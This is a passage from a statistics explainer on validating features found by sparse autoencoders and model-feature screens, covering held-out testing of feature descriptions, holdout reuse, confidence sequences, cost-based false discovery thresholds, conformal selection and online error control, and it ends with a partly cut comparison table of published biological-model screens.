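Here the description is used to predict when the feature activates, so precision is the share of texts with the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that contain the concept. If the description matches the feature perfectly, δ is zero and the description predicts the outcome exactly as well as the feature does.

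At realistic levels of accuracy, this guarantees very little. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.79, and the feature and the concept each occur in 5% of texts. Then δ is 0.21/0.95, or about 0.22. If the feature has a difference of 0.16, the described concept could have any difference from zero to 0.38. The formula helps explain where the loss comes from, but researchers still have to test the description.

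Movva and colleagues measured the loss from poorly matched descriptions on Yelp restaurant reviews. For each of 20 features that predicted the star rating, a language model wrote ten descriptions, and the researchers compared the one that best matched the feature with the one that matched it worst. The best match predicted ratings better for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, the best match was about disputes over bills or refunds and explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst was about managers responding to a complaint and explained 0.3%, which was not significant, so a researcher who happened to get that description would have dropped a real finding.

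It helps to test the feature and its description separately on the new data, because a failed description alone doesn't show what went wrong.

| Feature on new data | Description on new data | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The described concept is related to the outcome |
| Passes | Fails | A real feature with a poor description, or an unreliable labeller |
| Fails | Passes | The concept is related to the outcome, but the feature is a poor detector of it |
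| Fails | Fails | A false hit, or too little data |

### HypotheSAEs on headlines, reviews and speeches

Movva and colleagues' method, HypotheSAEs, combines a screen with a test of the descriptions on held-out texts. It has five steps:

1. Convert every text into a vector of 1,536 numbers with a ready-made embedding model, and train a small SAE on the vectors from the training texts.
2. Fit a lasso regression that predicts the outcome from all the features, and raise its penalty until exactly 20 features keep a non-zero coefficient.
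3. For each of the 20, show the language model GPT-4o ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this three times and keep the description that best separates 100 strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones, according to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini read every held-out text and mark whether each of the 20 descriptions applies. The activations play no further part.
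5. Regress the outcome on all 20 sets of marks. A description counts as significant at p < 0.0025, which is 0.05/20.

The second step, the lasso, does not control the error rate. It returns 20 features even if the outcome is random, so the last two steps have to filter out the false ones. Because the regression includes all 20 descriptions, a description that only repeats another one should also fail.

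They tried this on pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had randomly shown to different readers, on Yelp reviews, and on speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. The held-out sets had about 4,400 pairs, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speech excerpts. They kept all excerpts from the same speech on one side of the split. Upworthy had reused some headlines in several experiments, so they also made sure that no headline appeared on both sides.

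The three competing methods each produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. BERTopic clusters texts into topics, NLParam names the units of a small network trained to predict the outcome, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples.

| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Significant, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
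| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The gap is large, and chance can't explain much of it, since the correction allows at most a 5% chance of any false hit in each cell. HypotheSAEs is also much faster and cheaper than the two methods that rely most on a language model. On the speeches, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while NLParam took 15 hours and cost $70. To limit costs, the researchers gave those two methods at most 20,000 training texts, so part of the advantage on Yelp and Congress comes from HypotheSAEs using 200,000 and 114,000 texts.

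The number of significant hypotheses is a crude score, however. With 10,000 texts, even tiny effects can be significant. One of HypotheSAEs' 15 hypotheses for Congress, about economic growth, corresponds to a difference of one percentage point in the share of Republican speakers. Six of its 15 Yelp hypotheses are about poor service or rude staff, which most readers would call one finding, though all six remained significant in a joint regression. The headline results are more interesting because 15 hypotheses remained significant after the researchers added five hypotheses from an earlier study of the same headlines to the model, and the combined model ranked headline pairs better (an AUC of 0.70 compared with 0.59, where 0.50 is guessing).

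Held-out texts from the same source as the screening data share that source's peculiarities. The hypothesis most strongly tied to Republican speakers was use of the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", and the next strongest were mentions of committee hearings and the scheduling of votes. Republicans controlled both chambers in those years, and the majority party runs the schedule. The association replicated because the held-out speeches came from the same Congress, and it might well reverse if the majority changed.

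The 15 hypotheses that failed could have failed for either of the reasons in the previous table. Movva and colleagues compared the predictions from the 20 raw features with those from the 20 descriptions, which gives a rough idea of how much is lost by naming the features. Naming them reduced the explained variation by six percentage points on Yelp and did not reduce it on Congress. Their matching score may miss some of the loss, because all 200 texts used to compute it activate the feature at least weakly. It can't measure how often the concept appears in texts where the feature is inactive.

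### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives valid p-values for hypotheses chosen without using it. A researcher who sees a description fail, rewrites it and tests the new version on the same texts has begun fitting the description to those texts too.

Measured accuracy can be inflated when the held-out data was also used to choose the features. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 columns of pure noise for 20,000 cases with random labels, and held out half of the cases. Their simulated analyst kept the columns that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, by at least one standard error in each, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's measured accuracy on the held-out half was above 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%.

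By luck alone, about 5% of the columns, or 500, pass both checks. Each has a negligible spurious correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels. But 500 of them add up to 7.6, while the noise in the sum grows only to √500, or 22.4. That puts the two classes 0.34 standard deviations either side of zero, which gives the 63% accuracy. The held-out half was no longer an independent test of the total, because the analyst had already used it to check single columns. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped.

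Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the answers on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more answers. The number of questions it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of disagreements grows no faster than about the square of that size. In the noise experiment, it reported no spurious accuracy beyond its tolerance of four percentage points. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the columns were related to the label. The experiment's settings were looser than the proof requires, so the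 experiment is better evidence for the practical version than the theorem is.

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a simpler method for researchers who want only a few true findings. The analyst explores one part of the data freely, while someone else tests each proposed hypothesis on the other part and reports only "pass" or "fail", with no p-value. Suppose the analyst stops at the first pass or after 100 attempts. Every answer before the last is then "fail", so the analyst could have listed all 100 hypotheses in advance, and a threshold of 0.05/100 is valid.

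Each pass increases the number of paths the session could have taken. If the analyst continues after the first pass and stops at the second, the first pass could have come at any point, and different proposals could have followed it in each case. Counting every possible path gives 5,050 hypotheses, so the threshold drops to about 10⁻⁵. The method therefore suits a search for a handful of findings but would be poor for confirming 80 features one at a time. A researcher with 80 candidates should fix the list first and test them all at once.

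Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could keep the held-out data themselves. This seems the most practical of these ideas for a public dataset that many groups screen, because no single group can know how often the others have looked at the data. The journal needs to record its answers, since each one weakens the protection against false discoveries.

### Checking the results as they arrive

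Reusable holdouts limit false discoveries when researchers test new hypotheses on the same data. False discoveries also become more likely when researchers test one hypothesis repeatedly as data accumulate. For example, someone who ablates a feature on more and more prompts, checks the average effect every hundred prompts and stops once it is significant will too often find an effect that isn't there.

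Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts confidence sequences to such experiments. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any point. This requires more data. For a score between 0 and 1, the standard Hoeffding interval, which allows for the largest possible variance, is accurate to within 0.05 after 738 prompts, while the simplest confidence sequence of the same kind needs about 4,200.

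A version based on betting needs far fewer observations. For each possible value of the true average, the method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new observation so that, if that value is right, the money does not grow on average. In that case, the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so the researcher can rule out any value for which it does. When the observations vary little, the method rules out wrong values quickly.

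Asiaee tried this on GPT-2 Small with a task in which the model has to identify who received something. The test corrupts the prompt, restores the activity of 13 of the model's attention heads and measures how much of the correct behaviour returns. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish a recovery of at least 90%, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875. The reduction in runs was typically ten- to thirtyfold. For ablations on a large model, that could decide whether checking a shortlist is practical.

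The guarantee covers one hypothesis chosen in advance. For 80 candidates, the researcher should divide the 5% error rate by 80, so the imaginary money has to grow 1,600-fold instead of twentyfold. That takes about 2.5 times as many runs per feature, because the money grows exponentially. Tests of features with strong effects finish early, which frees up runs for the rest. Asiaee expects methods that control the false discovery rate to do better than this Bonferroni correction, but had not yet added them.

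The result also holds only for the kind of intervention the researcher declared. In Asiaee's tests on a small digit-recognition network, one simplified copy agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A shortlist confirmed by changing a few values at a time could therefore fail when many are changed at once.

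## Setting the error rate by the cost of follow-up

Researchers often use a false discovery rate of 5% or 10% out of habit, whatever they plan to do with the hits. But a hit that an analyst can check with a database query shouldn't have to meet as strict a standard as one that needs an experiment on mice. With rough estimates of the cost of a follow-up and the value of a true finding, a researcher can set the threshold with a short calculation.

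### When a hit is worth testing

Let c be the cost of following up one hit, B the value of confirming a true feature, and L the hit's local false discovery rate. The follow-up costs c either way and returns B with probability 1 − L, so the expected gain is

(1 − L)B − c

which is positive when

L < 1 − c/B

If a true finding is worth twice the cost of the follow-up, the researcher should follow up any hit that is less than 50% likely to be false. If a true finding is worth 100 times the cost, even a hit that is 98% likely to be false is worth following up.

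Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, state the same rule as L ≤ 1/(1 + ω), where ω is the loss from a false hit divided by the gain from a true one. The two versions agree because here a false hit loses c and a true one gains B − c. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, define L without a prior, as the proportion of null features among those with a given test statistic. This addresses the objection of some statisticians to giving a hypothesis a probability of being true, since a feature either is related to the label or isn't. Under this definition, the same cut-off is still the best among rules that judge each feature by its own statistic alone.

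In the invented screen of 20,000 features, 100 of them real, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Value of a true finding | Test hits with L below | Threshold for p | True hits | False hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 times the cost | 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 53 | 1 |
| 2 times | 50% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 73 | 9 |
| 10 times | 90% | 0.003 | 87 | 57 |
| 100 times | 99% | 0.016 | 96 | 325 |

The researcher usually has to guess the value B, but a rough guess can be good enough. Suppose a true finding is worth ten times the cost of follow-up, but the researcher thinks it is worth only twice as much. The resulting list leaves out 14 true features that the best list would include, but the researcher still gets 89% of the best possible net gain.

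### The average hit and the last hit

Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% gives about 80 hits in the invented screen, 72 of them true. The weakest hit has a z of about 3.54 and a 47% chance of being false, compared with an average of 10% across the list. Following it up is worthwhile only if a true finding is worth at least 1.9 times the cost of the experiment.

Suppose each follow-up costs $90,000 and each true finding is worth $100,000. Testing all 80 hits costs $7.2 million and returns 72 findings worth $7.2 million, so the researcher gains nothing. Under the rule, testing stops where L reaches 10%, which leaves 54 hits. These cost about $4.9 million to test and return findings worth about $5.3 million. Soloff and colleagues make the general point that a researcher who breaks even when 10% of hits are false should never choose a 10% false discovery rate, because the whole list is then worth no more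 than an empty one.

In their simulation of 64 tests, a quarter of them on real effects, the last hit on a Benjamini–Hochberg list with a 20% target was more likely to be false than true. They propose the support line procedure, which controls the error rate of the last hit:

1. Choose the largest acceptable probability ℓ that the last hit is false.
2. Sort the m p-values. For each rank k, subtract k × ℓ/m from the k-th smallest p-value. Rank zero scores zero.
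3. Find the rank with the lowest result. That feature and all those before it are hits.

Here is the calculation for the ten p-values that illustrated Benjamini–Hochberg earlier, with ℓ = 10%. The last four ranks all score above zero.

| Rank | p-value | p-value minus 0.01 × rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | −0.0148 |
| 3 | 0.014 | **−0.016** |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.046 | −0.004 |
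| 6 | 0.068 | 0.008 |

The procedure accepts three features, while Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% accepted five. The fourth and fifth p-values lie between 0.014 and 0.046. If all ten features were null, about 0.32 of them would fall in that interval on average, so the estimated false share of these two features is 0.32/2, or 16%. With ℓ = 20%, the procedure accepts both.

For independent tests in which smaller p-values are stronger evidence, Soloff and colleagues prove that, averaged over repeated screens, the last hit is false with probability π₀ℓ, where π₀ is the share of null features. Their large-sample formula suggests that in the invented screen, with ℓ = 10%, the last hit's true L would exceed about 17% in one screen out of twenty. In their simulations, correlation between tests raised the error rate above the target, most of all when every pair was equally correlated. *A Local False Discovery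 Rate Framework for Compound p-values* (2026) proves that the procedure works for large numbers of weakly dependent tests, a condition that a hundred features all responding to one hospital's template do not meet.

### What one more true feature costs

The price of a looser threshold is the number of extra follow-ups it takes to find one extra true feature.

| Change in threshold | Extra hits | Extra true hits | Follow-ups per extra true feature | At $100 each | At $50,000 each |
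|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.001 | 72 | 52 | 1.4 | $140 | $69,000 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 193 | 14 | 14 | $1,400 | $690,000 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 800 | 4.5 | 178 | $18,000 | $8.9 million |

At p < 0.01 and $50,000 per follow-up, the last 14 true features on the list cost $690,000 each, although the average cost per true feature is only about $156,000.

Querying an existing dataset, such as checking whether a diagnosis code predicts the same outcome in another hospital's records, might take an analyst an hour or two. If each query costs $100, then $1,400 per extra true feature is cheap and p < 0.01 is a sensible threshold.

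The cost per hit of a plate assay, in which a robot runs hundreds of small experiments on one plastic plate, depends mostly on whether the hits can share an assay. Ohio State University's *Cost structure* gives a typical set-up fee of $10,000 for imaging or cell-sorting screens, plus $2.50 per well. Harvard Medical School's *Fee Summary* lists $6,336 for setting up a gene-silencing screen and $304 for each plate of its library. *Screening Prices 2025*, from the Vienna research institute CeMM, lists €6,400 for developing an assay but only €44 for a standard 384-well plate. If each feature points to a gene and one assay can test all the genes, four wells per hit cost $10 at Ohio State's rate, and the 14 extra true features cost about $140 each, excluding set-up. If every feature needs its own assay, each follow-up costs about $11,000 and each extra true feature about $150,000.

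The best available cost figure for animal work comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which tried to repeat influential cancer experiments. The project budgeted $25,000 to $35,000 per study, but *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* (Grens) reports that the cost came closer to $40,000. At that price, loosening the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 costs about $550,000 per extra true feature. Even this is probably too low for planning. According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, the project completed 50 of the 193 experiments it set out to repeat, and its animal experiments needed samples 25% larger than the originals on average. If half of the experiments a laboratory starts never produce a usable result, the cost per result doubles. Studies in patients will often cost even more, so only the strongest hits are worth testing that way.

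### Budgets and imperfect assays

The rule assumes that the researcher can pay for every worthwhile follow-up. With $2 million and animal studies at $40,000 each, the researcher can afford 50 and should test the 50 hits with the lowest L, regardless of any false discovery rate target. In the invented screen, about 49 of them would be real.

When follow-ups differ in price, the researcher should rank hits by expected value per dollar, (1 − L)B/c. If all true findings are equally valuable, a hit that is 90% likely to be false but needs only a $100 query ranks well ahead of a hit that is 10% likely to be false but needs a $40,000 experiment. On average, queries like the first yield one true finding per $1,000 spent, while experiments like the second yield one per about $44,000.

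A laboratory may also have to divide a budget among several diseases. *ConfHit* (2026) describes a method for the similar problem of designing molecules for several purposes at once. For each purpose, the method finds the smallest set of candidates that contains at least one success at a chosen level of confidence, then adjusts that level until the sets use up the budget. In two drug-design tests, the share of purposes with a success was consistently higher than the method estimated.

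The follow-up itself also makes mistakes. Suppose an assay detects 80% of real features and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. Of the 193 hits between p = 0.001 and p = 0.01, it would confirm about 11 real features and nine false ones, so 44% of the confirmations would be wrong. Applied to the 100 hits below 0.001, the same assay would confirm 64 real features and one false one. An imperfect assay therefore favours a stricter screen. If a wrong confirmation does harm D, the condition for testing a hit becomes

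(1 − L) × sensitivity × B − L × false-positive rate × D > c

Repeating an assay doesn't catch its systematic errors. *Towards a systematic assessment of assay interference* examined compounds in the public PubChem database that had been through more than 257 assays each. Among the 41,609 that were active unusually often, 93% were also active in confirmatory assays. Some of these compounds may really act on many targets, but others could pass both rounds by interfering with how the assays measure activity. A feature that responds to a hospital's template would also pass every test on that hospital's notes, which is a good reason to choose a follow-up with different sources of error from the screen.

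### Missed discoveries and overlapping hits

A researcher who misses a real feature loses B − c, the gain they would have made from testing it. The rule already accounts for this, provided B is realistic. People tend to pay more attention to false leads, because failed experiments show up in the accounts and missed discoveries don't. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that decides which treatments go on to clinical trials. The replication project showed that preclinical research produces many findings that don't hold up, but how often it screens out treatments that would have worked is unknown.

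B should be higher when nobody is likely to screen the data again. If the dataset is public and other groups will screen it next year, missing a feature may only delay its discovery. If the data come from the only tissue samples of a very rare disease, the loss could be permanent.

Overlapping hits reduce B. If 40 hits reflect five distinct findings, following up all of them at $40,000 each costs $1.6 million, while following up one from each group costs $200,000. Once a feature for swollen ankles has passed, confirming three more like it adds very little. If the first one fails, the other three are also less likely to pass, so it makes sense to test the features in each group one at a time.

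### Publishing or using an unconfirmed hit

Sometimes nobody does a follow-up before acting on the hit. If a true claim brings a benefit B and a false one does harm H, publishing the claim as established is worthwhile when

L < B / (B + H)

H includes the money other people spend following up a false claim. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* cites two companies, Bayer and Amgen, that tried to reproduce dozens of prominent findings and succeeded with 11% in one effort and 25% in the other. Neither company released its data or said which effects it had tested, so the figures are hard to judge. If one false claim leads ten laboratories to spend $40,000 each, H is $400,000. If B is $100,000, L would then have to be below 20%.

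In medical care, H can be far larger than B. If wrongly using a marker does 99 times as much harm as rightly using it does good, L must be below 1%. Only about 31 of the 100 real features in the invented screen meet that threshold on the first sample, so the rest would need confirmation on separate data before doctors used them.

The researcher who publishes the claim bears little of H, which gives journals and regulators a reason to set the threshold. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) works out what a regulator should demand when researchers decide for themselves which studies to run. In a simple case with J treatments to test, the right significance level for each test, with costs measured against the researcher's payoff, is

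fixed cost / J + cost per treatment + cost of the participants in each treatment group

If a study's costs don't depend on the number of tests, doubling that number halves the significance level for each test, as in a Bonferroni correction. If each test adds a substantial cost, that cost discourages researchers from testing hopeless ideas, so the correction can be weaker. Feature screens are very close to the fixed-cost case because testing one more feature costs almost nothing. This is a good reason to set strict thresholds for published claims from these screens, even when a loose threshold is right for a researcher's own list of features to follow up.

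### Learning from earlier follow-ups

A laboratory that has tested hits before can use the results to choose among new ones. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed a method called conformal selection for shortlisting drug candidates and job applicants. Applied to features, one version would work like this:

1. Train a model on some of the past hits to predict whether a hit will pass its follow-up, using information such as its test statistic, how often the feature fires and the detection score of its description.
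2. Score the remaining past hits, which form the calibration set, and all the new ones.
3. For each new hit, count the calibration hits that failed their follow-up despite a higher score. Add one, and divide by the size of the calibration set plus one. This is the hit's p-value.
4. Run Benjamini–Hochberg on these p-values.

At a 10% target, on average at most 10% of the selected hits will fail their follow-up. This guarantee holds even if the model predicts badly, though the list will then be short. It covers the result of the follow-up, which is what the person paying for it wants to know, whereas a test of association covers only the screen.

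Jin and Candès tried the method on 41,127 compounds tested for activity against HIV, about 3% of them active. They trained a small neural network on 60% of the compounds, calibrated on 20% and selected from the remaining 8,200 or so.

| Target for the false share | Compounds selected | Actual false share | Share of active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 9.6% | 8% |
| 20% | 64 | 19.6% | 17% |
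| 50% | 240 | 49.5% | 41% |

A list that is half false may be the best of the three for a laboratory, though it would look careless in a paper. Raising the target from 20% to 50% adds about 176 compounds, of which roughly 70 are active. Finding each extra active compound therefore takes about 2.5 tests, compared with about 33 when testing compounds at random.

The more obvious approach, selecting every compound that the model labels active with 90% confidence, yielded about 80% inactive compounds. The 90% applies to all compounds, most of which are inactive and easy to label correctly, so the error rate can be much higher among the few that the model selects.

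Conformal selection requires the past hits to resemble the new ones. Jin and Candès warn that this may fail in drug discovery, where chemists choose which compounds to test. A laboratory that has only followed up its most promising hits has the same problem. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) considers what happens when the share of true candidates changes. If failures score the same way among past and new candidates, the guarantee still holds as long as failures were at least as common among the past candidates. A laboratory that calibrated on film-review features and then screened for a rare disease would not meet this condition, because failures would be more common among the new candidates.

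The calibration set also has to be large enough. With 500 past hits, the smallest possible p-value is about 1/501. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% on a full dictionary of 20,000 features would then select nothing unless at least 400 features reached that minimum. On a shortlist of 100 features, two would be enough. The method therefore belongs after the screen, for deciding which hits to test.

Counting failures makes sense only if each one wastes about the same amount of resources. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends the approach to candidates that take different amounts of resources to follow up, and limits the resources wasted instead of the number of failures. The method can also reward candidates that differ from a reference set, which would help with overlapping features.

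### Weighting the tests by prior evidence

The researcher may have reason to think some features are more likely to be real than others. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 features in the invented screen fire mainly on clinical language, and these include 50 of the 100 real ones. A hit with z = 3.54 then has a 15% chance of being false if it is among the 2,000, and a 62% chance if it is among the other 18,000. If a true finding is worth twice the cost of a follow-up, the researcher should follow up the hit in the first group but not in the second, even though the p-value is the same.

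Differences of this size do occur. *Institutional profile* describes an Australian-led project that tests compounds from academic chemists against bacteria and fungi. Against one class of bacteria, 0.66% of these compounds were confirmed hits, compared with 0.03% of compounds from commercial collections.

A simple way to use such information is to give each feature a weight, with the weights averaging one, and divide its p-value by the weight before correcting. As with a filter, the researcher must choose the weights without using the labels. In the example, a weight of 5 for the 2,000 clinical features and 5/9 for the rest raises the expected number of true hits under Bonferroni from 28 to 32. If the clinical features contain only ten real ones, their proportional share, the expected number falls to 26. *Optimal P-value Weighting with Independent Information* (2017) also concludes that,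 in general, good weights can add a lot of power and poor ones lose little.

Weights can also stand for costs, a use that is easily confused with weighting p-values. *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* (2017) separates the two. Dividing p-values by weights still controls the ordinary FDR, whereas a weighted FDR, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1997, counts each false hit in proportion to its cost. Suppose a list has nine hits that each need a $100 query and one that needs a $40,000 experiment, and only the expensive one is false. Then 10% of the hits are false, but 98% of the follow-up money is wasted.

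An easier option is to split the hits by type of follow-up and apply the cost rule to each group. *Error-rate and decision-theoretic methods of multiple testing* suggests this for gene-activity data, if each group has enough tests to estimate its own error rates. The threshold would then be loose for hits that need a query and strict for hits that need mouse experiments.

### Screen after screen

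Suppose a laboratory runs 60 screens over several years, each with Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%. Ten of them resemble the invented screen, and the other 50 have no real features. Each of these 50 has a 10% chance of producing a hit, so about five will. The laboratory will then report findings from about 15 screens, and in about five of them every hit will be false. This is hard to see when all the hits are pooled, because about 800 of them come from the other ten screens.

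Benjamini–Hochberg can't correct across the whole series, because it needs all the p-values at once. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for tests that arrive one at a time. Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed the original idea, in which the researcher starts with an allowance of error, uses some on every test and regains some with each discovery. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) describes this allowance as a kind of wealth.

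Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, gave the first procedures that control the FDR itself in this setting. The simpler one, LOND, starts with a fixed series of levels that add up to the target and multiplies each level by one plus the number of discoveries so far. For a 10% target, the level for test i could be 0.1/[i(i + 1)]. The threshold for the tenth test is then 0.0009 if the first nine produced no discoveries and 0.0045 if they produced four. By the hundredth test, a laboratory with no discoveries would need p < 0.00001. The other procedure, LORD, bases the threshold on the time since the most recent discovery.

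It seems sensible to apply a procedure such as LOND to whole feature screens. The researcher shuffles the labels to get one p-value for the hypothesis that no feature in the dictionary is related to the label, then uses LOND to decide whether the screen counts as a finding. The researcher picks individual features only after this step. After a series of screens without findings, the next screen would have to reach a smaller p-value, which is what the laboratory in the example needs.

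This framework can also account for side information and costs. *Contextual Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2019) presents a method that learns the thresholds from information about each hypothesis, much like the weights above. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Cook and Zhu, 2022) covers tests that need expensive new data. Its rule also chooses how many samples to collect for each test, given a prior probability that the test's null hypothesis is true.

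*Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) proves FDR control when the p-value of each null hypothesis is independent of the other p-values. A laboratory that screens the same 400 patients for one outcome after another doesn't meet that condition.

### Conventions in other sciences

Scientists in other fields use very different thresholds. The table applies four of them to the invented screen. The last column gives the ratio of the loss from a false hit to the gain from a true one at which that threshold would be the best choice.

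| Field | Usual threshold | True hits | False hits | Loss from a false hit ÷ gain from a true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug screening | 3 standard deviations | 87 | 54 | 0.12 |
| Gene expression | FDR of 10% | 72 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Particle physics | 5 standard deviations | 19 | 0.01 | 460 |
| Genome-wide association | p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 | 0.001 | 3,000 |

The last column shows how badly a threshold borrowed from genetics or physics can fit a screen of another size. It doesn't measure how serious geneticists or physicists think a mistake is, since their thresholds suit their own searches.

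Drug screeners can set a lenient threshold for hits because retesting a compound is cheap. *Development and application of a high-throughput screening assay*, a search for malaria drugs, says a hit is commonly defined as three standard deviations from the mean, but used two to catch more candidates. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data* cites a screen of 284,220 compounds against an opioid receptor in which 51 proved active. If the measurements followed a normal distribution, about 384 inactive compounds would score more than three standard deviations above the mean. Even if all 51 active compounds did too, 88% of the 435 hits would be false. Harvard charges academic users $5 to pick out an extra compound for retesting, so picking out all 435 would cost about $2,200. The retests would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the cost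 of missing a drug.

Screeners can also raise the share of real hits by choosing what to test more carefully. *QSAR-Based Virtual Screening* gives typical hit rates of 0.01% to 0.1% for testing large collections and 1% to 40% when a model first predicts which compounds to test. Researchers screening model features can likewise test fewer, better-chosen ones.

In gene-expression studies, a list of genes is usually a starting point for further work, so researchers tolerate a known share of false hits. Particle physicists generally ask for five standard deviations before claiming a discovery. They search many possible signals, and another laboratory often can't repeat the experiment without a comparable accelerator, so a false claim is hard to correct. Announcing that a feature is a marker for a disease is more like claiming a discovery in physics than like screening drugs.

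### How often genetic hits lead to drugs

Genetics offers evidence that hits from a large screen can predict success in very expensive follow-ups. About 10% of drug programmes that enter clinical trials end in an approved drug. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease with 81,939 reported links between genes and traits. In 2,166 pairs, genetic evidence linked the target to the same disease or a very similar one. Programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 trials to the market. If 9% of unsupported programmes succeed, about 23% of supported ones do, and a company needs about four supported programmes per approved drug instead of eleven unsupported ones.

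Drug programmes did better when researchers were more confident about which gene was responsible for the association. They did best, with 3.7 times the success rate of programmes without genetic support, when the evidence came from a catalogue mainly of rare single-gene diseases. Minikel and colleagues found no significant relation between success and the size of the genetic effect or the year the association was discovered. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, also found that approval rates more than doubled when the causal gene was clear. For model features, this suggests paying to work out which of several overlapping features is responsible before starting an expensive experiment.

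Researchers discovered most of the genetic support behind the figure of 2.6 after the drug programmes had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that it remains unclear how much it would help to choose targets this way in advance. The figure also covers only targets that companies had already taken into trials, so it doesn't give the chance that a newly discovered association will lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues counted one launched drug target among the 217 genes that genome-wide studies had found before 2020, not counting targets with single-gene evidence, and two among the 645 found since. Among 19 genes with single-gene evidence, there were four. A company that started a programme for every one of the 862 genes would waste nearly all its money, although the associations may be real. In the cost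 rule, B must therefore include the chance that a real feature turns out to be useful. If only one confirmed feature in 200 leads to a treatment worth $100 million, B is $500,000.

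## Judging published screens of scientific models

A reader who has only the published paper can check how many tests the researchers ran, what cut-off they used, how many hits to expect by chance and whether any hit held up on new data. Biological models suit this kind of check because biologists have spent decades labelling genes and proteins, which gives readers many known answers to compare features with.

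### Seven screens side by side

Simon and Zou matched features of the protein model ESM-2 to known concepts. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, looked for motifs, short sequence patterns with a particular function, in a larger version of ESM-2. They added a penalty to SAE training that makes a feature respond similarly to residues close together in the chain, because motifs usually span several neighbouring residues. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also applied SAEs to protein models in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*.

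Two screens concern models trained on the gene activity of single cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, an atlas by Ihor Kendiukhov, covers 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from a similar model, scGPT. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026) covers 5,120 features from one layer of a third model.

The other two concern DNA. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, reported a feature that responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's DNA. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) retested that feature in *LAMBDA*. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its work on Pleiades, which the company Prima Mente built to model DNA fragments in blood.

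In the table, "not stated" means that the researchers give no answer, and "not checked" leaves the question open.

| Screen | Features and labels | Statistic and cut-off | Correction | Null or baseline | Independent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | 10,240 features per layer, six layers, 433 concepts | F1 above 0.5 | None; the same cut-off on held-out proteins | Model with shuffled weights; neurons | 25,000 proteins from the same database |
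| Gujral and colleagues | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Hou and colleagues | 40,960 features, 270 motifs | Best AUROC for each motif; above 0.9 is a match | Not stated | Standard SAE | Not stated for motifs; 127 protein domains for stability |
| Kendiukhov | 107,052 features, five databases | Fisher's exact test on each feature's top 20 genes | Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%; family not stated | 50 main axes of variation per layer (Geneformer) | None for the labels; knockdowns of 100 genes for regulation |
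| *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* | 5,120 features, gene-function terms | Enrichment of top genes, q below 0.05 | q-values; family not stated | Neurons; independent components | Not stated |
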